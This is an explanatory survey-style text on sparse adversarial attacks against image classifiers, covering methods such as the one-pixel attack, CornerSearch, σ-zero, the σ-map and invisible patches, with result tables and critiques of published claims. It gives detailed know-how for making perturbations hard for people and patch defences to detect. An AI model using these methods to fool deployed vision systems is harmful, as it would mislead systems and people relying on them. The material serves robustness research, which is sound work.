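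To make the problem manageable, the attack also writes each pixel as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and optimises v, which keeps the pixel between 0 and 1. It tries different values of c, as the earlier search did. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the attack fools networks protected by defensive distillation, against which other attacks barely succeed. This defence trains a network on another network's output probabilities. Carlini and Wagner also use the L2 attack as the inner step of an L0 attack, which looks for pixels it can leave unchanged.

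Attacks that minimise the distance from the original image need many gradient computations for each image, whereas FGSM needs one. Dong and colleagues add that these attacks transfer poorly and are not guaranteed to stay within a given budget. When Mądry and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's loss in PGD, their hardened CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% accuracy, almost the same as the 45.8% it kept under ordinary PGD with the same budget of 8.

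## How few pixels must change to fool a classifier?

Unlike the fast gradient sign method, a sparse attack may change at most k pixels, but it can set each of them to any value between 0 and 1.

For a linear classifier, choosing the best k pixels is easy. The attacker multiplies the size of each weight by how far that pixel can move in the direction that raises the score, then changes the k pixels with the largest products. No other set of k pixels does better, because each pixel's contribution to the score doesn't depend on the others. Suppose the numbers (0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 0.4) from the earlier four-pixel example are the weights of a linear score, and the attacker can change one pixel to raise it. The second pixel has the largest weight in absolute value, and if its value is 0.9, darkening it to 0 raises the score by 0.45. If its value is only 0.1, darkening it to 0 raises the score by just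 0.05, so brightening the fourth pixel from, say, 0.3 to 1 is better, because that raises the score by 0.28.

The number of pixels an attacker must change depends on how unevenly the classifier's weights are distributed. In the earlier example of a 224 by 224 photograph, all 150,528 values had weights of magnitude 0.01, and moving each value by 1/255 shifted the score by 5.9. An attacker who can move each value by 0.5 needs to change only about 1,180 of them to get the same shift. If some of the weights were ten times as large, changing 118 of the values with those weights would be enough. Sparse attacks therefore work best on classifiers whose scores depend heavily on a few places in the image.

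### Why networks make the choice hard

A network's gradient predicts the effect of small changes, but a sparse attack makes large ones, often at least half the range from black to white. Pixels also interact, so two changes that achieve little separately may fool the network together, and two that both look promising may achieve no more than one of them. The attacker therefore has to choose a set of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, which gives 523,776 pairs and about 9 trillion sets of five, before the attacker has picked any colours. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that finding the smallest L0 solution is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

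Reducing a pixel's change from 0.3 to 0.2 does not lower the L0 count, which falls only when the change reaches exactly zero. The count's gradient is therefore zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent cannot use it to choose which pixel to restore.

Published counts also use two different units. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count whole pixels. Cinà and colleagues count each colour value separately, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to change rather than 1,024 pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) treats a budget of 120 pixels as 360 values. Converting values to pixels is less exact, because a perturbation of 12 values may change as few as four pixels or as many as 12.

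### Letting the gradient pick the pixels

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, starts with no changes and adds pixels until the network gives a chosen wrong label t. For each pixel it computes how quickly the output for t would rise, and how quickly the outputs for all the other classes together would fall. If either moves the wrong way, the pixel scores zero. Otherwise its score is the product of the two rates:

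Sᵢ = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |sum of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over all classes j other than t|

The attack pushes the highest-scoring pixels to their limit, usually two at a time, then recomputes the scores and repeats. It never undoes a change, so one that later proves unnecessary still counts toward the number of changed pixels.

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead starts with many changed pixels and reduces their number. It begins with a successful L2 perturbation, which may alter every pixel, and estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by the gradient at the attacked image. It restores the pixel that contributes least, prevents it from changing again, and reruns the L2 attack on the remaining pixels. When the L2 attack no longer succeeds, the method returns the last successful perturbation. The remaining pixels can adjust after each removal, but every round requires a new optimisation.

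SparseFool, which Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard published in 2019, minimises the L1 size of the perturbation, the sum of the absolute changes, instead of the number of changed pixels. To see why this still changes few pixels, suppose that a wrong class in the four-pixel example trails the correct one by 0.06. Closing the gap with the second pixel alone takes a change of 0.12. Using only the fourth takes 0.15, and changing all four equally takes 0.05 each, or 0.2 in total. The solution with the smallest L1 size therefore changes the pixel with the largest weight first, and changes the next one only if the first reaches black or white before the gap closes.

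SparseFool applies this to a network. It uses DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary and treats the boundary there as flat. It then changes pixels in order of weight until the image reaches that flat boundary. The real boundary curves, so the label may not have changed yet. If it hasn't, the attack repeats these steps from the new image. SparseFool is fast, but the smallest L1 change may not be the one that alters the fewest pixels.

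Croce and Hein also adapted projected gradient descent to a pixel budget. Their PGD₀ takes an ordinary gradient step, keeps the changes to the k pixels that changed most within the valid range, and restores the rest to their original values. The attacker must choose k in advance, so finding the smallest k that works requires a separate run for each value tried.

### Searching without gradients

An attacker who changes only one pixel can search directly for a change that works. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) describe each candidate change by five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. They start with 400 random candidates and improve them by differential evolution, a search method that needs only the network's output probabilities. The usual formula makes a new candidate by adding half the difference between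 two existing candidates to a third. If the third has horizontal position 10 and the other two have positions 20 and 12, the new one has position 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 12) = 14. The search compares each new candidate with one parent and keeps whichever works better for the attack. It runs for at most 100 rounds.

The results for CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels, depend heavily on which version of the test set the attack used:

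| Network | Kaggle version | Kaggle version, random search | Original test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The Kaggle version contains rotated, clipped and blurred images and some with bad pixels. Su and colleagues also included Kaggle images that the networks already misclassified, taking the network's own label as the one to change. For the original test set they used only images that the networks classified correctly, so those lower figures are the better guide to how often one pixel is enough. Random search, which tries random pixels and colours, fooled two of the networks on more than 40% of the Kaggle images, so pixels that can change the label can't be rare.

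Changing one pixel out of 51,529 (227 by 227) fooled AlexNet on 16.04% of 150 ImageNet photographs. AlexNet's average confidence in the wrong labels was only 22.91%, partly because the search only lowered the probability of the correct class and didn't target another. AlexNet correctly classified only 57% of the unaltered images, so many of the photographs were probably close to a decision boundary before the attack.

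It was far easier to make the classifier mistake a cat for a dog than for an automobile, although changing a single pixel in one picture of a dog could get it classified as any of the nine other classes.

Su and colleagues suggest that Goodfellow's account, in which many tiny changes add up, may not be needed to explain why classifiers are so sensitive. That seems too strong. The attack changed the single pixel by an average of 123 to 158 of the 255 levels per colour channel, and even in a linear model one large change can affect the output as much as many small ones. On the original test set, the one-pixel attack failed on about two-thirds or more of the images.

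Sparse-RS, a random search that Croce and colleagues published in 2022, extends the approach to larger sets of pixels. It starts with k pixels and their colours, repeatedly replaces some of them with other pixels in new colours, and keeps a change if it brings the network closer to a mistake. It replaces fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on. Like the one-pixel attack, it needs only the network's outputs.

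### CornerSearch step by step

Croce and Hein took a more systematic approach with CornerSearch, which also works from the network's scores alone.

CornerSearch begins by testing changes to one pixel at a time. With red, green and blue as axes, the possible colours fill a cube whose eight corners are black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. CornerSearch tries all eight at every pixel, which takes 8,192 test images for one CIFAR-10 picture. For a linear classifier, the best colour is always at a corner, because each channel should go to whichever extreme raises the score. For a neural network, this is only a sensible guess, but it avoids searching the inside of the cube.

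If any single change fools the network, the attack stops. Otherwise, it ranks the changes separately for each wrong class by how much they raise that class's score relative to the correct class's. It also makes one extra ranking using whichever wrong class has the score closest to the correct class's. Repeating the test after each choice of pixel would take a lot of computation, and a poor early choice would make the later choices worse.

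CornerSearch instead keeps the top N changes in each ranking and samples combinations of k of them. It draws the change in position i with probability

P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1)/N²

With N = 100, each draw has a 1.99% chance of picking the top-ranked change and a 0.01% chance of picking the last, and three-quarters of the draws come from the top half. This favours changes that work well alone but still allows other combinations. The attack starts with k = 2 and tries 1,000 combinations per ranking. If none succeeds, it moves on to k = 3, and so on up to a cap. No combination depends on an earlier one, so the network can process them in large batches.

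For CIFAR-10, a full round at one value of k uses up to 10,000 images. Nobody could run this many queries against an online service unnoticed, but the number is practical for measuring a network's weakness.

### The comparison of 2019

Croce and Hein compared attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used a Network in Network classifier for each dataset and limited CornerSearch to changing 50 pixels. The pointwise attack in the table starts from a successful perturbation and restores pixels one by one.

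| Attack | Needs gradients | MNIST: success | MNIST: median pixels | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: median pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Yes | 99.6% | 46 | 100% | 47 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | Yes | 87.9% | 44 | 100% | 11 |
| SparseFool | Yes | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| Pointwise | No | 92.35% | 8 | 100% | 3 |
| CornerSearch | No | 97.38% | 7 | 99.56% | 2 |

On CIFAR-10, half the images needed no more than 2 of their 1,024 pixels changed. This fits the one-pixel results. With a median of 2, changing one pixel should work on fewer than half the images, and Su and colleagues reported 35.2% for the same type of network. The two attacks that don't use gradients needed the fewest pixels. A gradient at the starting image is a poor guide to the effect of a large change, such as turning a pixel bright yellow, whereas these attacks test the change directly.

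CornerSearch's advantage is less clear on larger images. The test used 89 photographs of 50,176 pixels each, all correctly classified by a ResNet-50 network. They came from Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. CornerSearch changed a median of 50 pixels and a mean of 106.7, while SparseFool changed a median of 101 and a mean of 143.2. But CornerSearch succeeded on only 93.26% of the photographs, against 100% for SparseFool, because Croce and Hein capped it at 1,000 pixels. It also took about 55 times as long.

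The cap affects how the averages compare. CornerSearch failed on six photographs, giving it a success rate of 93.26%. If its mean covers only the successes, counting each failure as 1,000 pixels would raise the mean to about 167, above SparseFool's, but would hardly change the median. CornerSearch therefore finds smaller perturbations than SparseFool for most photographs, but it is not always better. With a fixed budget of 100 pixels, CornerSearch fooled the network on 64.0% of the photographs, SparseFool on 49.4% and PGD₀ on 39.3%.

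### A smooth version of the count

The best-documented recent attack, σ-zero, goes back to gradients and replaces the L0 count with something that has a useful slope. Cinà and colleagues start from the fact that the count equals the sum of sign(δᵢ)² over all values, since the square is 1 for any change and 0 for none. They approximate sign(δᵢ) by δᵢ/√(δᵢ² + σ), which gives

L̂₀(δ) = δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + … + δ_d²/(δ_d² + σ)

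where d is the number of values in the image and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, almost a full unit. A change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Shrinking a small change now lowers the total, so gradient descent can act on it.

The attack minimises a loss plus this count divided by d. The loss is zero if the network mislabels the image. Otherwise, it is 1 plus the difference between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit. Dividing by d keeps the count term at or below 1, so no unsuccessful perturbation can score better than a successful one. σ-zero therefore does not have to search for a weighting constant, unlike Carlini and Wagner's attack.

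In practice the optimisation alternates between two phases. While the network still classifies the image correctly, the gradient mostly pushes towards a mistake. Once the network misclassifies the image, the loss term becomes flat and the count term shrinks the perturbation until the correct label returns. Then the cycle repeats.

The smooth count alone leaves many changes that are tiny but not zero, so after each step σ-zero sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises slightly whenever the network misclassifies the image, so that fewer changes survive, and falls when the network is right. In an ablation on a hardened CIFAR-10 network, the complete method changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 values. Without the zeroing step, the median was over 3,000. Adjusting τ during the attack did not change the median in this test, as long as the attack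 normalised its gradients.

### What σ-zero achieved

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and on 1,000 ImageNet images, using 18 networks, 16 of them with some form of robust training. The table compares σ-zero with the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which also follows gradients, and with the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from an image already in a wrong class and moves along the boundary towards the original. All three attacks ran for 1,000 steps. The figures count individual colour values, not pixels.

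| Network attacked | Median, σ-zero | Median, Brendel–Bethge | Median, FMN | Share fooled by σ-zero within 50 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, hardened | 16 | 19 | 29 | 99.98% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, hardened against L1 attacks | 32 | 34 | 52 | 73.02% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 95.9% |
| ImageNet, hardened transformer | 23 | 31 | 58 | 65.1% |

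The Brendel–Bethge attack comes close to σ-zero on most of these networks, but it took 232 seconds per image on ResNet-18, while σ-zero took 1.2. FMN took only 0.7 seconds but was less precise.

Five values out of roughly 150,000 is very few for an ImageNet network. However, these medians count an image as needing zero changes if the network already misclassified it. Robust training often lowers ordinary accuracy, so this counting rule can make a hardened network look more fragile than it is. One hardened ImageNet network had a median of 3, below the ordinary ResNet-18's 5, but it misclassified about 37% of images before any attack, compared with about 23% for ResNet-18. Two other hardened ImageNet networks had a median of 0.

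σ-zero's lead over attacks with a fixed budget is narrower than the paper's summary implies. The summary reports that σ-zero beat these attacks in 17 of 18 configurations, but in the detailed results for a budget of 24 values, at least one of them did better on four of the ten CIFAR-10 networks, always by a percentage point or less. With 10,000 queries instead of 2,000, Sparse-RS fooled one of the hardened networks on 82.94% of images at that budget, compared with 80.91% for σ-zero with 5,000 steps. Random search without gradients can therefore do better when the budget is small and many queries are allowed. σ-zero's lead was clearer on ImageNet, where it fooled the hardened transformer on 78.8% of images with a budget of 100 values, compared with 66.3% for the next best attack.

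σ-zero was compared with 11 other attacks but not with CornerSearch, so these results don't show which of the two needs fewer changes. SparseFool appeared in both studies, with very different results. Croce and Hein's own implementation always succeeded on CIFAR-10, with a median of 12 pixels changed. In the σ-zero experiments, SparseFool succeeded on only 56.56% of images for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with a median of all 3,072 values changed. The networks and units differ, but not by enough to explain such a gap, so the implementation or its settings probably matter a great deal. Results from the two studies should therefore not be combined in one ranking.

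### Attacks and benchmarks since

*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a newer attack that also uses a smoothed L0 count. It can count single values, whole pixels or larger groups of pixels, so an attacker can limit the number of changed patches instead of scattering isolated changes.

σ-zero itself was still in use as a yardstick in July 2026. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built ensembles of attacks for 30 robust models, with a procedure that gives more queries to whichever attack improves the result most. With 4,000 queries per image to spend on L0 attacks, the procedure gave 3,200 to σ-zero and its random restarts. It gave 600 to a method that relaxes the L0 count and 200 to FMN. With 12,000 queries, σ-zero's share was still 8,500.

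These ensembles came within two percentage points of the best result from the whole pool on models not used to build them. But the L0 pool contained only those three attacks, so the benchmark shows only that σ-zero is the strongest of the three. Two of the researchers also worked on σ-zero. Independent confirmation is hard to find because AutoAttack, the standard tool and the one used for the public RobustBench ranking, has no L0 version. Scionis and colleagues note that existing benchmarks do not cover robustness to sparse perturbations.

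### The altered pixels usually stand out

An attack that changes very few pixels can still be easy to notice. The fewer pixels an attack alters, the more it has to change each one, and CornerSearch sets its pixels to corners of the RGB colour cube, such as pure red or cyan, regardless of the surrounding colours. In one photograph, it altered only 0.04% of the pixels, but Croce and Hein describe them as clearly visible. Su and colleagues say that JSMA's changes, to about 4% of the pixels, can be obvious to the eye.

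Su and colleagues were more hopeful about their own attack. They proposed the number of altered pixels as a practical measure of how noticeable a change is, and argued that limiting it could help to hide an attack, but they tested neither claim on people. The argument is plausible for a single pixel in a 227 by 227 photograph, and they circled the altered pixel in red in their examples so that readers could find it. In a 32 by 32 image, which people normally view enlarged, one bright pixel shows up as a coloured square.

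Spreading the change over a few more pixels can make it fainter. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) changes five pixels, using a search that also penalises large changes. The average change was 19.39 levels per channel, compared with 123 to 158 for the one-pixel attack. The paper says these smaller changes should be less perceptible and, based on its own examples, that few or none of the altered pixels are noticeable.

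Sparse changes can also be easy for software to detect. *USAD* (2026) tested statistical detectors on attacks that changed between 10 and 100 pixels, and the two strongest caught them in nearly every setting.

Cinà and colleagues accept that L0 perturbations are easy to see and say it is a misconception that they should be invisible. The purpose is to find out how few inputs must change to mislead a model. Croce and Hein see an L0 attack as a test of how a classifier would cope with failed camera pixels, dirt on a windshield or a sticker on a refrigerator, none of which needs to go unnoticed. They also wanted attacks that are hard to see, so they added the σ-map, which limits how much each pixel can change according to the texture around it.

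## Can a sparse attack also be hard to see?

A sparse attack is much harder to see when it changes pixels only where the image already varies, but it then has to change many more pixels.

The simplest way to hide the changes is to cap them, so that no colour value moves by more than a fixed amount. Modas and colleagues suggested this for SparseFool. Croce and Hein object to using one cap for the whole image, because a change that disappears in grass stands out in a clear sky. A cap small enough for the sky also rules out larger changes that would go unnoticed in the grass. In Croce and Hein's ImageNet examples, a cap of 0.05, about 13 steps on the 255-step colour scale, still left visible marks. They propose a σ-map instead, which sets a separate limit for every colour value in the image.

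### A limit for every pixel

Croce and Hein wanted to avoid two kinds of change that people spot easily: changes along horizontal or vertical edges, and changes of colour. For each value in the image, they take the standard deviation of three numbers: the value itself and its neighbours to the left and right. This is σx. The neighbours above and below give σy in the same way. The entry in the σ-map is

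σ = √min(σx, σy)

and the attack may replace the value x only by

y = (1 + λσ)x, with −κ ≤ λ ≤ κ

Here κ sets how strong the attack can be, and y must stay between 0 and 1. The red, green and blue values of a pixel share the same λ.

Suppose a value of 0.5 lies between neighbours of 0.4 and 0.6 both horizontally and vertically. The standard deviation of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 is about 0.082 (dividing by three), and the square root of that is 0.286. With κ = 0.4, the value can move by at most 0.4 × 0.286 × 0.5 = 0.057, or about 15 of the 255 steps. If the neighbours above and below are both 0.5 instead, σy is zero, so the minimum is zero and the value can't move, however much the row varies.

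Taking the minimum of the two deviations protects flat areas as well as horizontal and vertical edges. In a clear sky, both deviations are close to zero. Along a level horizon, the colour changes sharply from top to bottom but not from left to right, so the attack has to leave those pixels alone. Sharp diagonal edges aren't protected, because the colour changes in both directions and the σ-map treats them much like rich texture.

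The square root loosens the limit where the image varies only slightly. It turns a deviation of 0.01 into 0.1 and a deviation of 0.25 into 0.5, so a 25-fold difference in variation becomes a fivefold difference in the limit. A deviation of zero still allows no change.

Multiplying the values, rather than adding to them, helps to preserve colour. An orange pixel might have red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. If σ is 0.25 for all three and λ is 0.4, each value grows by 10%, to 0.88, 0.44 and 0.22, which gives a brighter orange with the same hue and saturation. If one channel varies more than the others around that pixel, the proportions shift a little. Multiplying also means that dark values can hardly change, and a value of zero can't change at all.

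Greyscale images have no hue to preserve, so Croce and Hein add λσ to a pixel's value. On MNIST they set κ to 0.8. Since σ can reach about 0.69 at a corner or a diagonal stroke, this allows some pixels to change by up to 0.55, more than half the range from black to white.

### Searching inside the limits

Croce and Hein adapted both of their sparse attacks to the σ-map. σ-CornerSearch differs from CornerSearch only in the colours it tries at each pixel. It tests the brightest and darkest versions of the pixel that the σ-map permits, (1 + κσ)x and (1 − κσ)x, whereas CornerSearch tests eight extreme colours. A CIFAR-10 picture therefore requires 2,048 trial images, a quarter as many as with CornerSearch.

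σ-PGD works like PGD₀, but after each gradient step it moves to the nearest image that respects the σ-map as well as the limit of k pixels. If a pixel's original values are xⱼ and the gradient step has moved them to yⱼ, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the λ that brings the pixel closest to yⱼ, which is λ′ = Σσⱼxⱼ(yⱼ − xⱼ) / Σσⱼ²xⱼ², summed over the three colour channels.
2. It clips λ′ to the range from −κ to κ, and further if any of the three values would otherwise leave the range from 0 to 1.
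3. It calculates how much closer the changed pixel is to yⱼ than the original pixel was, in squared distance. It keeps the changes to the k pixels with the largest gains and restores all the others.

For example, a mid-grey pixel might have 0.5 in every channel and σ = 0.286. The gradient step raises red to 0.6 and leaves green and blue unchanged. The formula gives λ′ ≈ 0.23, which raises all three values to about 0.533. The σ-map therefore makes the pixel a slightly lighter grey instead of redder.

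This procedure finds the nearest permitted image exactly, because the best λ for one pixel doesn't depend on any other pixel.

σ-PGD always changes all k pixels it is allowed, whereas σ-CornerSearch usually needs to change only a few. At the same κ, σ-PGD's changes are also easier to see. Croce and Hein suggest that this is partly because σ-PGD sometimes brightens one pixel and darkens the one next to it. Lowering κ from 0.4 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10 makes the changes harder to see, but the attack then fails more often.

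### What hiding costs

CornerSearch visibly altered 0.04% of the pixels in one of Croce and Hein's photographs. With the σ-map, the attack had to change 2.7%, or about 1,350 of the 50,176 pixels instead of 20. An attack with a single global cap also changed 2.7% of the pixels, but Croce and Hein call its changes clearly visible and those made with the σ-map imperceivable. Since both attacks changed the same share of the image, the difference in visibility must come from where the changes are and how large they are.

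The success rates fell as well. Croce and Hein attacked 500 test images from each of two datasets, using networks without any special defence:

| Network | Attack | Pixels allowed | Accuracy under attack | Correctly classified images fooled (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CornerSearch, any colour | 15 | 9.2% | 91% |
| MNIST | σ-PGD | 50 | 49.2% | 50% |
| MNIST | σ-CornerSearch | 50 | 80.4% | 19% |
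| CIFAR-10 | CornerSearch, any colour | 10 | 2.2% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | σ-PGD | 100 | 27.6% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | σ-CornerSearch | 100 | 52.4% | 41% |

(The last column compares the accuracy under attack with the networks' accuracy on their full clean test sets, 99.17% and 88.38%.)

On CIFAR-10, σ-CornerSearch fooled fewer than half as many images as CornerSearch, although it could change ten times as many pixels. Its limit of 100 pixels is nearly a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image, which is a lot for an attack described as sparse.

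Croce and Hein report a success rate of 50–70% for their hidden attacks on standard networks. σ-PGD's rate is in that range, but the rate is lower for σ-CornerSearch, which hides its changes better and produced the main examples of changes that are hard to see.

The claim that people can't see the changes is based on printed examples, some of them magnified. The examples are convincing evidence that the σ-map hides changes better than a global cap does, but Croce and Hein didn't test viewers, so nobody knows how often people would notice them.

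### Texture as camouflage

Researchers had already proposed hiding changes in busy parts of a picture. In *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced a distance that weights each pixel by how sensitive people are to changes there. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), which adapts the idea to tables of data, describes the weight as the inverse of the standard deviation around the pixel. A change of 0.05 therefore counts as 5 where the standard deviation is 0.01 and as 0.5 where it is 0.1.

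The weighted distance penalises changes in smooth areas, whereas the σ-map sets a firm limit on them. An attack that minimises the weighted distance can still make a conspicuous change to a smooth area if that change helps enough to fool the network. The σ-map prevents this, but it also rules out changes that might have been worth the risk of being noticed.

Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, measured texture by entropy instead. They discard colour, sort the grey levels around each pixel into bins, and calculate

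S = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of the neighbourhood in each bin. A patch of uniform grey has an entropy of zero, and the entropy rises as the patch contains a more even mix of different greys. The attack takes ordinary BIM steps, but multiplies the change at each pixel by a strength that depends on the entropy there. In their experiment with viewers, the strength was simply on or off, with the cut-off at an entropy of 4.2. If they measured entropy in bits, this is the variety of a patch with about 18 equally common grey levels.

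An attack restricted to part of the image needs more steps to succeed. In one demonstration, Göpfert and colleagues used random patterns to set how strongly to attack each pixel. With average strengths of 0.43, 0.14 and 0.04 over the image, the attack took 14, 17 and 86 steps, respectively, to make the network assign the wrong class, "slug", with more than 99% confidence. More steps mean larger changes to the pixels that the attack uses, so the method depends on placing those changes where people will overlook them.

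#### A test with 35 viewers

To test whether people overlook them, Göpfert and colleagues chose 80 ImageNet photographs. They made two altered copies of each, one with plain BIM and one with their entropy-based version, changing each copy until Inception v3 gave it a chosen wrong label with 99% confidence. The 35 participants saw 240 pairs of images side by side, in random order. A third of the pairs showed an original next to itself, a third next to its BIM version, and a third next to its entropy-based version. Each pair stayed on screen for five seconds, and participants then chose "Identical" or "Different" with no time limit.

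Participants compared the altered images with the originals and chose "Identical" for more than half of the entropy-based pairs but fewer than half of the BIM pairs. The difference was very large (a Cohen's d of about 2.29).

Göpfert and colleagues' own statistics contradict their conclusion that people do not perceive the entropy-based images as different from their originals. Participants almost always said "Identical" when the two images were the same, but significantly less often for the entropy-based pairs. A rate of "Identical" answers above 50% for those pairs shows only that people missed the changes more often than not. To show that the changes are imperceptible, the rate would have to match the one for identical pairs.

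The comparison with BIM also favours the new method somewhat. BIM could change each value by up to the full range from black to white to reach 99% confidence, so its images may have looked worse than they would have with a small limit on each change. The experiment is still good evidence that moving the changes into complex regions makes them harder to notice, because both attacks had to reach the same confidence on the same photographs.

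Some visible traces remained near strong edges. An edge can have high entropy because the area around it contains the greys of both sides, but people notice changes there more easily than in texture. The σ-map avoids this problem for horizontal and vertical edges.

### Invisible patches

An adversarial patch is sparse in a different sense, because it confines the whole attack to one connected region. Early patches were bright, conspicuous stickers. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, ICCV 2025) combines the σ-map formula with Luo and colleagues' weighted distance to make a patch that blends into the picture.

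Their attack first chooses where to put the patch. It gives every pixel an importance score using Grad-CAM, a method for finding the parts of an image that most influence a network's answer. It then multiplies each score by the local variation σ (plus a small constant), adds up the results within each possible patch position, and picks the position with the highest total. The chosen region therefore influences the network's answer and has enough texture to hide changes.

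The attack then starts from the original pixels and adjusts them to raise the probability of the target class. It adds the weighted distance to the loss, which discourages changes in smooth areas. At each step it averages the gradient over the three colour channels and scales the average by σ and by the pixel's own values, so the pixel becomes lighter or darker but largely keeps its colour. It stops when the target class's probability reaches 90%, or after 1,000 steps.

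The attack used a patch of 84 by 84 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph and made four ImageNet networks classify between 99.1% and 99.6% of the images as "toaster". This success rate is much higher than σ-PGD's, even though the attack had to produce one particular wrong label. But the networks and images were different, and the patch covers 7,056 pixels, or 14% of the picture.

Dutta and Zhang found that larger patches made the attack both more successful and harder to see. As with the σ-map, a larger area lets the attack change each pixel less.

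They also tested the patches on 28 people with a background in machine learning. Each participant compared 20 altered photographs with their originals. Half of the altered photographs contained an invisible patch, and half contained a patch made by ordinary PGD with a budget of 16/255. For each pair, participants could label the left image as adversarial, the right image, both or neither. They picked out the altered image in 4.2% of the pairs with an invisible patch and 94.5% of those with a PGD patch.

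The gap is large, and familiarity with adversarial examples should have made these participants better than most people at spotting them. But 4.2% could understate how often they noticed something, because someone with only a faint suspicion may have answered "both clean". A test that forced people to choose left or right would show whether such suspicions were better than guesses. The experiment also had no pairs of two clean images, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

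Kurakin and colleagues had treated changes of up to 16 steps as slight noise at most, but changes of that size were easy to find in the PGD patches, where they were confined to a square and shown next to the original.

Hiding the patch also helped it evade automated defences, some of which look for a region that stands out. Against six defences designed for patches, the attack still succeeded on 78.6% to 100% of images. Dutta and Zhang acknowledge that the attack doesn't compare each pixel's new value with its neighbours, so single pixels can become unnaturally bright or dark.

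### Limiting several norms at once

Other attacks ignore texture and limit more than one measure of size. *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts with a perturbation that is small in L2 or L∞ size and then removes the parts it doesn't need. The attack uses only the network's final label. It repeatedly sets a random part of the perturbation to zero, then raises the unimportance scores of the removed values if the network still gives a wrong answer and lowers them if it doesn't. It then finds the best cut-off score by binary search and sets every value that scores above it to zero.

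On MNIST this reduced the L2 size by 8.1% and left 47% of the pixels unchanged, but it still altered about 415 of the 784 pixels, far more than CornerSearch usually changes. Zhou and colleagues claim that the perturbations are harder to see, but smaller norms are weak support for this because even faint changes show against a digit's blank background.

#### How much do large changes matter?

Attacks with an L1 budget tend to make a few large changes, as SparseFool does. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) asked how much of these attacks' success would remain if no single colour value could change by more than a cap c.

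Suppose a step of the attack proposes changes of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, and the L1 budget is 0.30. Without a cap on individual changes, the attack finds the nearest permitted perturbation by subtracting 0.05 from each change and setting negative results to zero, which leaves 0.25, 0.05, 0 and 0. With a cap of 0.16, it subtracts only 0.01 from each and then cuts the largest to 0.16, which leaves 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. Both results add up to 0.30, but the capped one changes four values instead of two.

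An attack succeeds far more often when the cap applies throughout than when it trims the largest changes after the attack has finished. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, FMN fooled the network on about 92% of images when the cap applied throughout, but on only 3.8% when it was applied afterwards. FMN looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so trimming that perturbation usually makes it fail.

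Shirian and colleagues tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 with three attacks on six undefended networks. For each of the 18 pairs of attack and network, they chose the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success. The table gives the results for two of the networks. APGD-L1 is a version of PGD for L1 budgets that adjusts its own step size. SLIDE, also a gradient attack, changes only the values with the largest gradients at each step. The L1 budget was 4 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet.

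| Network | Attack | Cap, in steps of 1/255 | Success without cap | Success with cap | Fall in largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | APGD-L1 | 16 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 32 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | FMN | 16 | 96.0% | 92.3% | 73% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | APGD-L1 | 4 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 97% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SLIDE | 8 | 86.3% | 83.4% | 80% |
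| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | FMN | 8 | 89.7% | 88.8% | 84% |

Across all 18 combinations, the median attack kept 97% of its success while its largest change fell by 80%. The 97% is partly a product of the method, since Shirian and colleagues chose caps that kept at least 95%. The tightness of the caps is more informative, as none of the 18 had to be looser than 32/255. Results were less consistent for networks with adversarial training. On two transformers trained against L∞ attacks, APGD-L1 lost more than 5% of its original success even with the loosest cap, 64/255.

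Some attacks succeeded more often with a cap than without one. APGD-L1's success rate against an ImageNet transformer rose from 63.5% to 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed successful perturbations. In such cases, keeping 95% of the original success rate is an easier target because the original rate was lower than it could have been.

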